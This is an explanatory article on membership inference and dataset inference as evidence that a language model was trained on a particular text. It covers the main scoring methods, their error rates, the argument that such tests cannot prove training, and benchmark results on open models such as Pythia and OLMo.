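# Membership inference and dataset inference as proof that a language model was trained on a text

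## What the tests claim to show and how they work

Membership inference tests whether a given document was in the data used to train a machine-learning model. Dataset inference does the same for a collection of documents. Both work from the finished model's output, so a person can run them without seeing the training data. That makes them attractive in a dispute that is now common, where an author believes that a company trained its language model on her books and the company does not disclose what it used.

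Developers commonly withhold details of their training data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, observed that developers had become reluctant to publish what their data contained, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, noted that this reluctance was growing as datasets got larger. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, sketch how a test might settle whether a developer used an author's work. An author gathers perhaps 100 passages that she thinks the developer used. An arbiter, such as a law-enforcement agency, obtains closer access to the model than the public has, runs the test and reports the result. It remains an open question whether a number computed from a model's output can replace inspecting the training data.

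Researchers first worked on membership inference in genomics, where knowing that someone's record belongs to a study's patient group can reveal a diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues applied it to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained "shadow" models on data they controlled, recorded how those models responded to records inside and outside their training sets, and trained a classifier to recognise the difference. Because the concern was privacy, papers still call the test an "attack" and the tester an "adversary". In that research the tester usually knows the true answer and can check every verdict, whereas in the author's dispute only the developer knows it.

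### Why a model may find a familiar text easier

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, set out the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

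$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Multiplying thousands of small numbers is awkward, so researchers take the logarithm of each probability and reverse its sign. The resulting negative log-probability is 0 for a token that the model was certain of, and it grows as the token becomes less expected. Its average over the text is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;M)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

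Some papers report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. It ranks texts in the same order.

Training adjusts the model to lower this loss on the training texts. Each time a passage comes up, the training algorithm shifts the model's weights slightly to make the words that actually follow more probable. Much of the gain carries over to other texts, as the model gets better at English, detective novels or legal boilerplate. Some of the gain may be specific to the passage, and only that part is evidence of membership, but the loss does not separate it from the rest.

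When a model has a clearly lower loss on its training texts than on fresh texts from the same source, it "overfits". Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that overfitting is enough for membership inference to work, and that in some settings the tester's success is directly proportional to the gap. (Overfitting is not strictly necessary. They also built a malicious training algorithm whose models generalise well and still reveal exactly which records they contain.)

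On average, a large language model's loss is only slightly lower on its training text than on unseen text. Carlini and colleagues put the difference at about 10% for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, even though the model went through its training data about twelve times. Developers of later models typically make only one pass, or close to it, which makes the difference smaller. But a model can memorize some texts far more strongly than the typical one, and the same researchers got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of training passages word for word.

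### Five scores

A membership score is a number the tester computes from the model's output on a document. Duan, Suri and colleagues compared five commonly used scores in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In the versions below, a lower score is evidence of membership.

The simplest score is the loss itself, which researchers usually credit to Yeom and colleagues:

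$$f(x)=\mathcal{L}(x;M)$$

The loss score is flawed because a text can have a low loss just by being easy to predict. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, point out that repetitive or very simple sentences get high probabilities even when the model wasn't trained on them, and that this effect largely outweighs the effect of training. When Carlini and colleagues ranked GPT-2's own output by perplexity, the top of the list included a lot of text that just repeated one phrase. The remaining four scores are meant to correct for how easy a text is to predict.

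One correction is to subtract the loss that a second model, the reference model, assigns to the same text:

$$f(x)=\mathcal{L}(x;M)-\mathcal{L}(x;M_{\text{ref}})$$

If both models find the passage easy, the easiness cancels. What remains should be whatever the first model knows about this passage and the second does not. For that to work the reference model ought to have learned from the same kind of text without having seen the document, and such a model is hard to come by when everybody collects data from the same web. (Testers with a great deal of computing power can train many reference models and run a likelihood-ratio test, which is stronger.)

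A cheaper correction replaces the second model with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program:

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathcal{L}(x;M)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

Here $\text{zlib}(x)$ is the size of the text after compression. Repetitive text compresses to a very small size, so dividing by that size raises its score, which counts as evidence against membership. The formula divides the average loss per token by the total compressed size, so a longer text tends to get a lower score just because it is longer. The comparison is therefore fair only between texts of similar length. Carlini and colleagues, who introduced the idea, applied it to samples of exactly 256 tokens.

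Mattern and colleagues compared the document with altered copies of itself, which they called neighbours:

$$f(x)=\mathcal{L}(x;M)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}_i;M)$$

The neighbourhood attack uses BERT, a small model that fills in blanks, to replace one word at a time with a plausible substitute, and keeps the 100 most likely results as the neighbours $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_n$. A model that was not trained on the sentence should assign the original and its neighbours about the same probability. If the original is much more probable, the test classifies the sentence as training data. However, a writer's own choice of word is often better than a machine's substitute, so one would expect some gap in favour of the original even in text that the model was not trained on.

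The fifth score, Min-K% Prob, comes from Shi, Ajith and colleagues, who supposed that an unseen text usually contains a few words that take the model by surprise, while a text from the training data contains fewer. So they ignored the easy tokens and averaged over the hardest $k$ per cent, a set written here as $S_k(x)$:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{|S_k(x)|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k(x)}-\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

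They tried values of $k$ from 10 to 50 and chose 20. Their version leaves out the minus sign, so a high value indicates membership. Duan and colleagues reversed the sign, so in their paper a low value indicates membership. Zhang and colleagues objected that the method tends to wrongly flag unseen texts made up mostly of common words, since these contain few unlikely tokens to begin with. A successor, Min-K%++, restated in *Gap-K%* (2026), tries to fix this by comparing each token's probability with those of the other tokens that could have appeared in its place.

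Which correction works best depends on what data the tester has. Mattern and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on 60,000 news summaries and set each test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen summaries as training data. The plain loss identified 3.50% of the training summaries, and the neighbour comparison identified 8.29%. The reference method identified 18.90% when its second model was trained on other summaries from the same collection, but less than 5% with reference data that an outsider could realistically get. The model tested was small and had received extra training on a narrow dataset, conditions that favour the tester.

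### One example by hand

A ten-token sentence might have negative log-probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 4.0, 0.5, 1.2, 0.1, 6.0, 0.4 and 0.2. They add up to 13.0, so the loss, which is their mean, is 1.30. The Min-20% score is the mean for only the least likely 20% of tokens, here the two at 4.0 and 6.0, so it is 5.0. The model gave each token at 0.1 a probability of about 90%, and the token at 6.0 about 0.25%.

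The other three scores need more measurements. Suppose the sentence has a loss of 1.50 under a reference model, its neighbours have an average loss of 1.45 under the model in dispute, and zlib compresses the sentence to 50 bytes.

| Score | Value | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.30 | The losses of similar texts that the model certainly did not train on |
| Loss minus reference loss | 1.30 − 1.50 = −0.20 | The same difference for those texts; the reference model has already allowed for easiness |
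| Loss divided by zlib size | 1.30 / 50 = 0.026 | The same ratio for those texts, at a similar length |
| Loss minus neighbours' mean loss | 1.30 − 1.45 = −0.15 | The same difference for those texts |
| Min-20% Prob | 5.0 | The Min-20% scores of those texts |

None of the values is evidence until the right-hand column is filled in. A loss of 1.30 might be very low for experimental poetry but fairly high for a software licence. Even a negative difference from the reference model may only mean that the disputed model is the better model.

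The example also shows what Min-K% Prob is designed to detect. Suppose training on the sentence had made only the rare eighth token less surprising, lowering its value from 6.0 to 3.0. The loss would drop from 1.30 to 1.00 and the Min-20% score from 5.0 to 3.5. The Min-20% score drops more because it leaves out the eight easy tokens. A bland sentence that the model has never seen, with every token at 0.3, illustrates Zhang and colleagues' objection. Both of its scores are 0.3, well below the training sentence's scores before or after the change.

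### From a score to an accusation

The tester picks a threshold and calls every document that scores below it a member (in the training data) and every document above it a non-member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it calls members. Raising the threshold increases both rates. Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

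A test can have above-chance average accuracy and still be useless for showing that a particular item was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed this with the plain loss score on an image classifier. The test was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was right every time. It could therefore reliably identify some non-members, but not members. With the threshold set for a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, its true positive rate (TPR) was zero.

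If an investigator screens 1,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, a test with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10% flags 50 members and 90 non-members, so most of the resulting accusations are false. A test with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% flags ten members and, on average, about one non-member. Yeom and colleagues measured a tester's success as TPR minus FPR. By that measure the first test is about four times as good as the second, but it is much worse for supporting an accusation. The stricter test misses 90 of the 100 members, so its failure to flag a document is very weak evidence that the developer did not train on it.

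Courts and statisticians are more used to the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as incriminating as the observed one if the model was not trained on the text (the null hypothesis). Suppose an arbiter has 1,000 comparable non-members, and four of them score as low as the author's chapter or lower. Counting the chapter itself, the p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.005. An arbiter who accuses only when the p-value is below 0.005 will wrongly accuse about one in 200 innocent developers. The probability that this developer used the chapter is not necessarily 99.5%, because it also depends on how plausible the accusation was beforehand. The p-value itself is valid only if the 1,000 texts really are comparable to the chapter.

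### One document or a whole collection

An author may want to know whether a developer used one particular short story, or whether it used her work at all. Membership inference tests the single story, so the result depends on one faint signal. Dataset inference scores many passages from her suspect set and many from a held-out set, such as her unpublished drafts, and tests whether the two groups differ on average. Maini and colleagues argue that this fits copyright disputes better, because authors usually complain about a body of work rather than one paragraph. Using many passages makes the test more sensitive, but a positive result does not identify which of her stories the developer used, or how many.

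The distinction between membership inference and dataset inference is less clear for books, because the tests usually run on passages of a few hundred words. In one trial, Shi, Ajith and colleagues cut each of 100 books into 100 excerpts of 512 words and reported the percentage of each book's excerpts that Min-K% Prob flagged, which they called the contamination rate. This rate has to be read alongside the test's false positive rate. If the test wrongly flags 10% of unseen excerpts, a book that the model was never trained on will have a contamination rate of around 10%. They also chose the threshold that gave the highest overall accuracy, which doesn't hold the false positive rate below any particular level.

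### What the tester needs to see

All five scores require grey-box access, which lets the tester obtain the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The tester needs these probabilities for the author's own words, so an interface that reports them only for text the model has generated is not enough. White-box access also includes the model's internal weights. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's written replies. Ordinary users have this level of access, and so does the author in most cases.

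Papers don't use these labels consistently. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues used "black-box" for access that included token probabilities, and so did the inventors of Min-K% Prob three years later. A claim that a test works on a black box may therefore assume more access than the author can get. Some tests do need only text, as *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on open models. Two of these question the model through prompts, and both averaged an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Maini and colleagues avoid the access problem by giving grey-box access to the arbiter, so the author doesn't need it.

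### Models whose training data anyone can check

Researchers can measure a test's error rates only on models whose training texts are known. They have mostly used Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, its public collection of text from more than 20 sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. Duan and colleagues took their members from the Pile's training portion and their non-members from its test portion, one of the smaller portions kept out of training. They then computed the five scores on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

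EleutherAI also published the order of Pythia's training examples, along with copies of the models saved during training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the copy saved at step 97,000 of 143,000, just before the end of the first pass through the data. It counted examples used before that step as members and examples not yet used as non-members. Since the order was random, the two groups should differ only in membership.

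The newer OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are equally open. Developers now train models in stages, first on broad data, then on selected high-quality material, and finally to follow instructions. According to Shi, Xiang and colleagues, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have fully accessible data for all three stages. They searched the whole OLMo 2 training set with an indexing tool called infini-gram and rejected any supposed non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the set. The texts they kept had an average overlap of about 5%.

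Researchers can only assume that results from these models also hold for a commercial system. Some evidence from open models supports this assumption. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues repeated their five best tests on three models from outside the OLMo family, no AUC changed by more than 0.04. But those three models had at most 7 billion parameters, and their training data was also public. Wang and colleagues could not build their test for Llama and Qwen, because the developers have released the weights but not the training data or its order.

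## What a proof of training would have to establish

An author who accuses a developer of training on her book has to show that the test would rarely produce a score as suspicious as the one she got if the developer had left the book out. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for an ordinary text nobody outside the company can show this, whichever membership score they use. Their position paper relies on argument and worked examples rather than new experiments.

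A proof of training must include an upper bound on the false positive rate, which is the probability that the test would flag a model that was not trained on the text. Without that bound, the developer can always reply that the score arose by chance.

### Two possible worlds

The usual null hypothesis is that the text was not in the training set. This is clear enough in a laboratory, because the researchers draw the training set at random from a larger collection they hold. It is vague for a model like ChatGPT, because countless possible training sets lack the text, including some that contain near-copies of it and some far larger than anyone could collect. To say how the model would have behaved without the text, one has to specify which of these sets the developer would have used instead.

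Zhang, Das and colleagues make the hypothesis precise by changing one thing only. Suppose that the developer has collected a dataset $D$ that includes the text $x$, and then flips a fair coin. On one side of the coin the developer removes $x$, which leaves $D_0$. On the other the developer keeps it, so that $D_1=D$. The hypotheses are then:

- $H_0$: the developer trained the model $f$ on $D_0$, without $x$.
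- $H_1$: the developer trained the model $f$ on $D_1$, with $x$.

The coin represents real events, such as a web crawler missing a page or a copyright filter deleting it. The text $x$ can be one paragraph or an author's collected works, so the argument applies to dataset inference too.

The tester computes a statistic $T(f,x)$, for example the loss, and rejects $H_0$ if the result falls in a region $S$ chosen to indicate membership. The false positive rate is

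$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x)\in S\right]$$

The most important part of the formula is the subscript, which means that the model varies while the text stays fixed. Training involves chance, for instance in the initial weights and the order of the data, so training twice on the same dataset produces slightly different models. Measuring the rate directly would mean training perhaps 1,000 models on $D_0$ and counting how many give the author's chapter a score low enough to support an accusation.

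Researchers can do something like this with small image classifiers. An outsider can't do it with a commercial language model because she lacks the dataset and, in most cases, the training procedure. Even if she had both, retraining large models would be too expensive.

The p-value of 5/1,001 in the earlier example came from a different calculation, in which the arbiter kept the model fixed and compared the chapter with 1,000 other texts. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that a rate measured across texts need not be related to a rate measured across retrainings.

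### The "bad" model

In their example, when the developer trains a model without $x$, the model's loss on $x$ comes out as 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. Its loss on every other text outside the training set is always 1. The tester accuses the developer of training on a text whenever the model's loss on that text is below 0.5.

Across retrainings without $x$, this test gives a false positive half of the time, so its true FPR is 1/2. A tester with access to a single model could not discover this. She might run the test on 10,000 texts that she knows the developer did not use, get a loss of 1 on every one, and report an FPR of 0. Testing another 10,000 texts would not help, because their losses don't show how the loss on $x$ varies between training runs.

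The example shows that the error in the usual estimate can be very large, and that a tester with only one model has no data to rule out such an error. No real model is likely to behave so starkly, though, and the example does not show that the estimate is far off in practice.

### A test with a known error rate

A test can avoid the problem if the text was chosen at random. Suppose a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number, one of a billion possibilities, to each article before posting it. If a model assigns that number a much higher probability than the others, the developer probably trained on it.

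Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of candidates and $|\mathcal{X}|$ for how many there are. The tester computes the model's loss on each candidate, sorts them from lowest to highest, and accuses if the real one is among the first $k$. Lemma 1 of Zhang, Das and colleagues covers the case where someone draws $x$ uniformly at random from $\mathcal{X}$, independently of the training data and of the training itself. In that case

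$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

The proof is short:

1. Take any one model $f$ that the developer might have trained without $x$, and sort the candidates by their loss under $f$.
2. At most $k$ candidates can occupy the first $k$ places.
3. The draw gave every candidate the same chance, and it had no influence on $f$. The chance that $x$ is among the first $k$ is therefore at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$.
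4. That limit is the same for every $f$. Averaging over all the models that training might have produced leaves it unchanged.

$$\text{FPR}=\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\big(\text{rank}(f,x,\mathcal{X})\le k\big)\right]\le\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}\right]=\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

The tester can draw 999 more numbers at random and rank the real one among the resulting 1,000, rather than score a billion. If she decides beforehand to accuse only when the real number ranks in the top ten, her false positive rate is at most 1%. The test doesn't require retraining a model or knowing what else the developer used.

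The ranking test also works on the bad model. Suppose there are 100 candidates, including the odd text, and the tester accuses only if the real text comes first, with ties broken at random. In half of the possible trainings, the odd text comes first, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it was the one drawn as the real text. In the other half, all candidates have the same loss, so the real text has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. The FPR is 1% in both cases, which agrees with the lemma.

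This guarantee applies before anyone knows the result of the draw. If an author happened to draw the odd text, the developer would face roughly an even chance of a false accusation. Such draws are rare, and the 1% already includes the risk from them.

### Three substitutes for a random draw

Authors do not normally choose their sentences at random, so testers look for comparison texts that could pass for the rest of $\mathcal{X}$. Zhang, Das and colleagues reject the three usual sources of such texts.

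For comparison, testers most often use documents written after the developer finished collecting data, which are certainly non-members. But these documents also differ from the suspect text in ways that have nothing to do with training. A news article about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 mentions events that no article from 2016 could mention, and style and subject matter also change over time. The older article may be easier for a model to predict for those reasons alone. Other researchers had already shown that this distribution shift spoils many academic evaluations. The position paper further concludes that no future score, however good, can avoid the problem, because the fault is in the comparison texts.

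A more careful tester uses documents from just before and just after the cutoff date, the last date from which the developer says it collected data. Researchers did this for OpenLLaMA, an open model with a February 2023 cutoff. They used research papers posted to the online archive arXiv in the month before and the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two sets of papers apart, which suggests that the distribution shift was small.

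That leaves other difficulties. The method only works for text published shortly before the cutoff, and only in sources that change slowly. Stated cutoff dates can be wrong, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training sets may contain some later material. (An error of that kind would usually favour the developer. If the supposed non-members were in the training data too, the suspect text stands out less.)

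The test may also have very little power. A February 2023 cutoff is only the date of the newest training data. If the developer downloaded its copy of arXiv a year earlier, every suspect paper in the comparison is a non-member, and the test will find nothing even though the developer trained on thousands of older papers. Recent texts are also less likely to be memorized, because other websites have had less time to copy them.

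The third source is the author's own unpublished drafts, which Maini, Jia and colleagues proposed as a held-out set. This comparison comes much closer to the lemma, because the author can claim that the published version was one of several she might have released. Still, a final version is normally more polished and complete than a draft, and a model might give it a lower loss for that reason. The author could perhaps reduce this difference by choosing her drafts well, but that would not answer a second objection from Zhang, Das and colleagues.

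### Harry Potter and Leo Osborne

Suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely to come up as "Harry Potter". (According to British statistics, Leo is about as common a first name as Harry, and Osborne about as common a surname as Potter.) The published book would then be no different in quality from the alternative, which would be identical except for the name.

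Suppose that a developer removes every excerpt of the book from its training data, or even trains only on freely licensed text such as Wikipedia. The null hypothesis is then true, because the model was not trained on the book. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that the model will very probably still have a lower loss on the real text than on the version about Leo Osborne. The training data still includes other writing about Harry Potter, such as encyclopedia articles, reviews, news stories and fan writing, but nothing about Leo Osborne. The ranking test would therefore give a false positive.

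The draw was fair, but the lemma also requires that the draw had no influence on the model, and here it did. Rowling publishes $x$, and other people read it and write about it. The developer then collects $D$ from a web that contains what they wrote, deletes $x$, and trains on the rest. Their writing about $x$ stays in the training data, so $f$ depends on which name she drew.

For each alternative name, a correct calculation would require someone to replace every mention of Harry Potter on the web, work out how popular culture would have changed (including how many parents would have named a son Harry), and train a new model on the result. The same reasoning weakens the evidence in an early lawsuit that ChatGPT could summarize the suing authors' books, because a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

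The Harry Potter case is a thought experiment, so it does not measure the size of the effect. The effect probably depends on how much other people wrote about a text. For a forum post that nobody quoted, it may be close to zero, and for a bestseller it could easily exceed the effect of training on the book itself. The objection is therefore stronger for famous works than for obscure writing. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a positive score may also come from a copy or close variant of the record in question rather than from the record itself.

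The objection doesn't apply to a random string hidden in a web page, because no one reads it or writes about it. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept these strings, called canaries, as sound evidence, along with watermarks and the extraction of long passages from the model.

### Ways round the objection

Some later work adds to the case against these tests. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that current scores depend heavily on exact wording, so they are less reliable if a developer paraphrased the texts before training. Other papers look for situations where the objection is weaker or does not apply.

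Canaries can't help an author whose work is already online and has already been used to train a model. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) accept that suitable held-out text is usually missing, but observe that many published documents already contain random strings. Programmers post cryptographic hashes, which are random-looking strings of fixed length computed from a file. Web pages contain shortened links and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The rules for generating these strings are public, so a tester can produce any number of new ones and rank the published string among them.

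This is close to a random draw made in the past. An Ethereum address, for example, has about $1.46\times10^{48}$ possible values, all equally likely beforehand, so a newly generated address will almost certainly not match one in the training data. Rossi and colleagues tested the method on Pythia and OLMo and report that it identified training data without false positives.

The method needs documents that contain such strings, which are mostly code and technical discussion, so it is no use to a novelist. Another problem is that the hash of a popular file may appear on hundreds of pages. If the developer trained on one of the others, the model may rank the string highly even though the developer left out the page in dispute.

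Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat membership inference as a problem of causal inference. Each text has two possible scores, one from a model trained with it and one from a model trained without it, but only one of them exists. They agree that the effect of training on a single text therefore cannot be determined from one model, but they show how to estimate the average effect over a population of texts without retraining.

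Their method first trains a classifier to estimate, from the content alone, how likely each text is to be a member. It then gives more weight to the non-members that most resemble members. In one test, they fine-tuned a small model on the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The loss score distinguished these titles from those of the second Trump administration with an AUC above 0.95. After the correction, the AUC fell to about 0.6, close to the result when the non-members were Biden titles kept out of training, so almost all of the apparent success had come from the difference between the two administrations.

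The correction works only if there are non-members that resemble each kind of member, and if changing one training text has little effect on the model's scores for other texts. The second condition largely rules out by assumption the kind of instability that makes the bad model a problem. The method also starts from texts known to be members, so it measures how well a test performs and cannot show whether a developer used a disputed book. Under these assumptions, "impossible" is too strong a word for estimating average error rates, though it still fits proving that one closed model was trained on one particular text.

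### Why a larger training set hides a single text

Even an accuser who knew her false positive rate exactly would need a signal to detect. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proved that, in a simple setting, the signal from any one example disappears as the training set grows.

Their model is a linear classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has some features that reveal its class, plus $D$ features of pure random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. ($D$ is a number here, not a dataset.) Training starts with all weights at zero and goes through the $m$ examples once, adding each example's features multiplied by its label. The weights on the noise features therefore end up as a sum over the whole training set:

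$$\mathbf{w}_2=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y^{(i)}\mathbf{x}_2^{(i)}$$

The membership score is the margin, which measures how firmly the classifier puts an input in its correct class. For a training example, the sum in $\mathbf{w}_2$ includes the example's own noise. Multiplying that noise by itself raises the margin by $D\sigma^2$ on average compared with a fresh example. But every input's noise is also multiplied by the noise of all the other training examples. The sum of those products has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{mD}$. So as $m$ grows, the average advantage of members stays the same while the standard deviation grows with $\sqrt{m}$.

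With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a random member has a higher margin than a random non-member is

$$\Pr(\text{member scores higher})=1-\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{D}{2m}}\right)$$

For 900 noise features, the formula gives 0.75 with 1,000 training examples, 0.538 with 50,000 and 0.504 with five million, and it approaches 0.5 as the training set grows. The theorem presents the formula as the tester's chance of a correct verdict, but the proof derives the AUC. The best possible accuracy on one example is slightly lower than the AUC. With 50,000 training examples it is about 0.527, close to the 0.526 printed in the paper. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) had already proved, in a different way, that a model leaks less information about membership as the training set grows.

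The theorem assumes a linear classifier, independent noise in each example, and a fixed number of features as the data grows, so it isn't a proof about language models, whose developers usually add parameters along with data. Real texts also vary widely in how distinctive they are and how often they are repeated, which presumably partly explains why GPT-2 could recite some passages while showing only a small average difference. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot themselves say that membership inference gets easier as a model gains parameters. The theorem gives a good reason to expect a weak signal from a typical text, but it doesn't limit how strong the signal from an unusual text could be.

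They used the result to argue for dataset inference. Averaging the margin over all $m$ training examples cancels the growth in scatter, so the chance of success no longer depends on $m$. That works for the case they had in mind, a company that suspects a rival of stealing its entire training set, but an author has only a small part of the data. By the same arithmetic, averaging over $n$ examples replaces $D/2m$ with $nD/2m$, so testing 100 passages among five million gives no better chance of success than testing one among 50,000.

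### When a close counterfactual model exists

Part of the argument against membership inference is that training data is secret and retraining is too expensive, which isn't true of some open models. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last stage of pretraining for a small OLMo 2 model with some documents swapped in, and used the officially released model as the counterfactual. For each pair of similar documents, a coin flip decided which one went into training. This is the kind of random draw the lemma requires, and it makes their false positive rates credible.

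Their results reduce the worry about bad reference models, at least for this model. Two official runs used the data in different orders. On documents that neither run had used, the difference between their average log-probabilities per token had a standard deviation of 0.0075. Training on a document once raised its log-probability per token by 0.0221 on average, relative to its partner. A tester who could follow the published recipe would therefore have a reference model nearly as good as the true counterfactual, even without matching the exact order of the data.

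So "cannot" is too strong a claim about every model, but the test is weak. With one threshold for all kinds of document, the basic comparison identified only 3.8% of the documents used once in training at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, even though its reference was the true counterfactual. A test with a close reference model also still needs comparable non-members. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues had kept out of training became more predictable too, apparently because the altered run included many other research papers. This shift was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself.

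For a closed commercial model, only the developer has the data and the training procedure needed to build such a reference. A court could order the developer to hand them over, but anyone with the training data could search it for the book without building the reference.

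## Tests on documents drawn from the same source

A score can appear to detect membership when it only reflects a difference in date or subject between members and non-members. To rule this out, researchers draw both groups from the same source and check whether the score still separates them. On open models it mostly does not, although results have been much better for computer code and some mathematics data than for ordinary prose.

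### Five scores on the Pile

In 2024 Duan and colleagues released MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile. They took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven of its sources, plus 10,000 of each from the Pile as a whole, and cut every document to at most 200 words. Then they computed the five scores on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI had trained these models on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, and the researchers used the copies saved near the end of the first pass. The largest model gave these AUCs:

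| Source | Loss | Reference | zlib | Neighbours | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.517 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.512 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.530 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.533 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.495 |
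| GitHub (mostly code) | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.683 |
| The whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.521 |

Outside GitHub, no score reached 0.6 on any of these models. The best result on the whole Pile was 0.558, where guessing would give 0.5. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the scores generally identified less than 3% of the members, compared with 1% for guessing.

An AUC of 0.558 is too weak to support an accusation. But with 10,000 documents on each side, the standard error is only about 0.004, so the two sets do differ slightly under this score, either because the model trained on one of them or because of some remaining difference in the documents.

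For the reference score, Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models and kept the one that worked best on documents whose membership they already knew. An accuser would not have that knowledge. With GPT-2 as the reference, the Wikipedia result for the largest model drops from 0.579 to 0.514. Averaging the scores from all eight references did not help.

The tests worked slightly better on larger models. On the whole Pile, the reference score rose from 0.511 for the 160-million-parameter model to 0.558 for the largest. Duan and colleagues also tested Pythia models trained on the original Pile, which includes duplicates. The reference score for those models reached 0.639 on Wikipedia, so the ceiling of 0.6 applies only to the models trained without duplicates.

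### Huge datasets, seen about once

One of the two explanations Duan and colleagues give for these results is that any one document barely changes a model trained for about one pass over a huge dataset.

They tested the effect of dataset size on copies of Pythia saved at different points in training. For each copy they drew the members from the 100 most recent training steps, so that the model had always seen them recently, and they kept the non-members the same throughout. The AUC started near 0.5, climbed quickly over the first few thousand steps, and then declined gradually as the model went through more data. (The model with 2.8 billion parameters was an exception and stayed near 0.5 throughout.)

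They attribute the decline to the model overfitting early on, when it has seen little data for its size, and generalising better later. The theorem about linear classifiers also gives reason to expect this. But developers usually make the weight adjustments smaller as training goes on, which could cause some of the decline.

To test the effect of repetition, they used models that other researchers had each trained on 55 billion tokens of web text. Some had seen 55 billion different tokens once, and others had seen a smaller selection up to 14 times. The AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of passes. This is the cleaner of the two experiments because every model had the same total amount of training, although more passes also meant fewer distinct documents.

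A third set of models fit the pattern less well. On Hacker News discussions, the AUC rose over the first few passes and then levelled off or fell. On mathematics problems, it fell with more passes. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model had too few parameters to keep memorizing sources that made up only a small part of its data, but they did not test this.

### Non-members made of familiar phrases

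Their second explanation is that many non-members aren't really new to the model. They measured this with 7-gram overlap, the share of a document's seven-word sequences that appear somewhere in the training data. For a document of $m$ words and sequences of $n$ words,

$$\text{overlap}(x)=\frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbb{1}\{x_i\dots x_{i+n-1}\text{ occurs in the training data}\}$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

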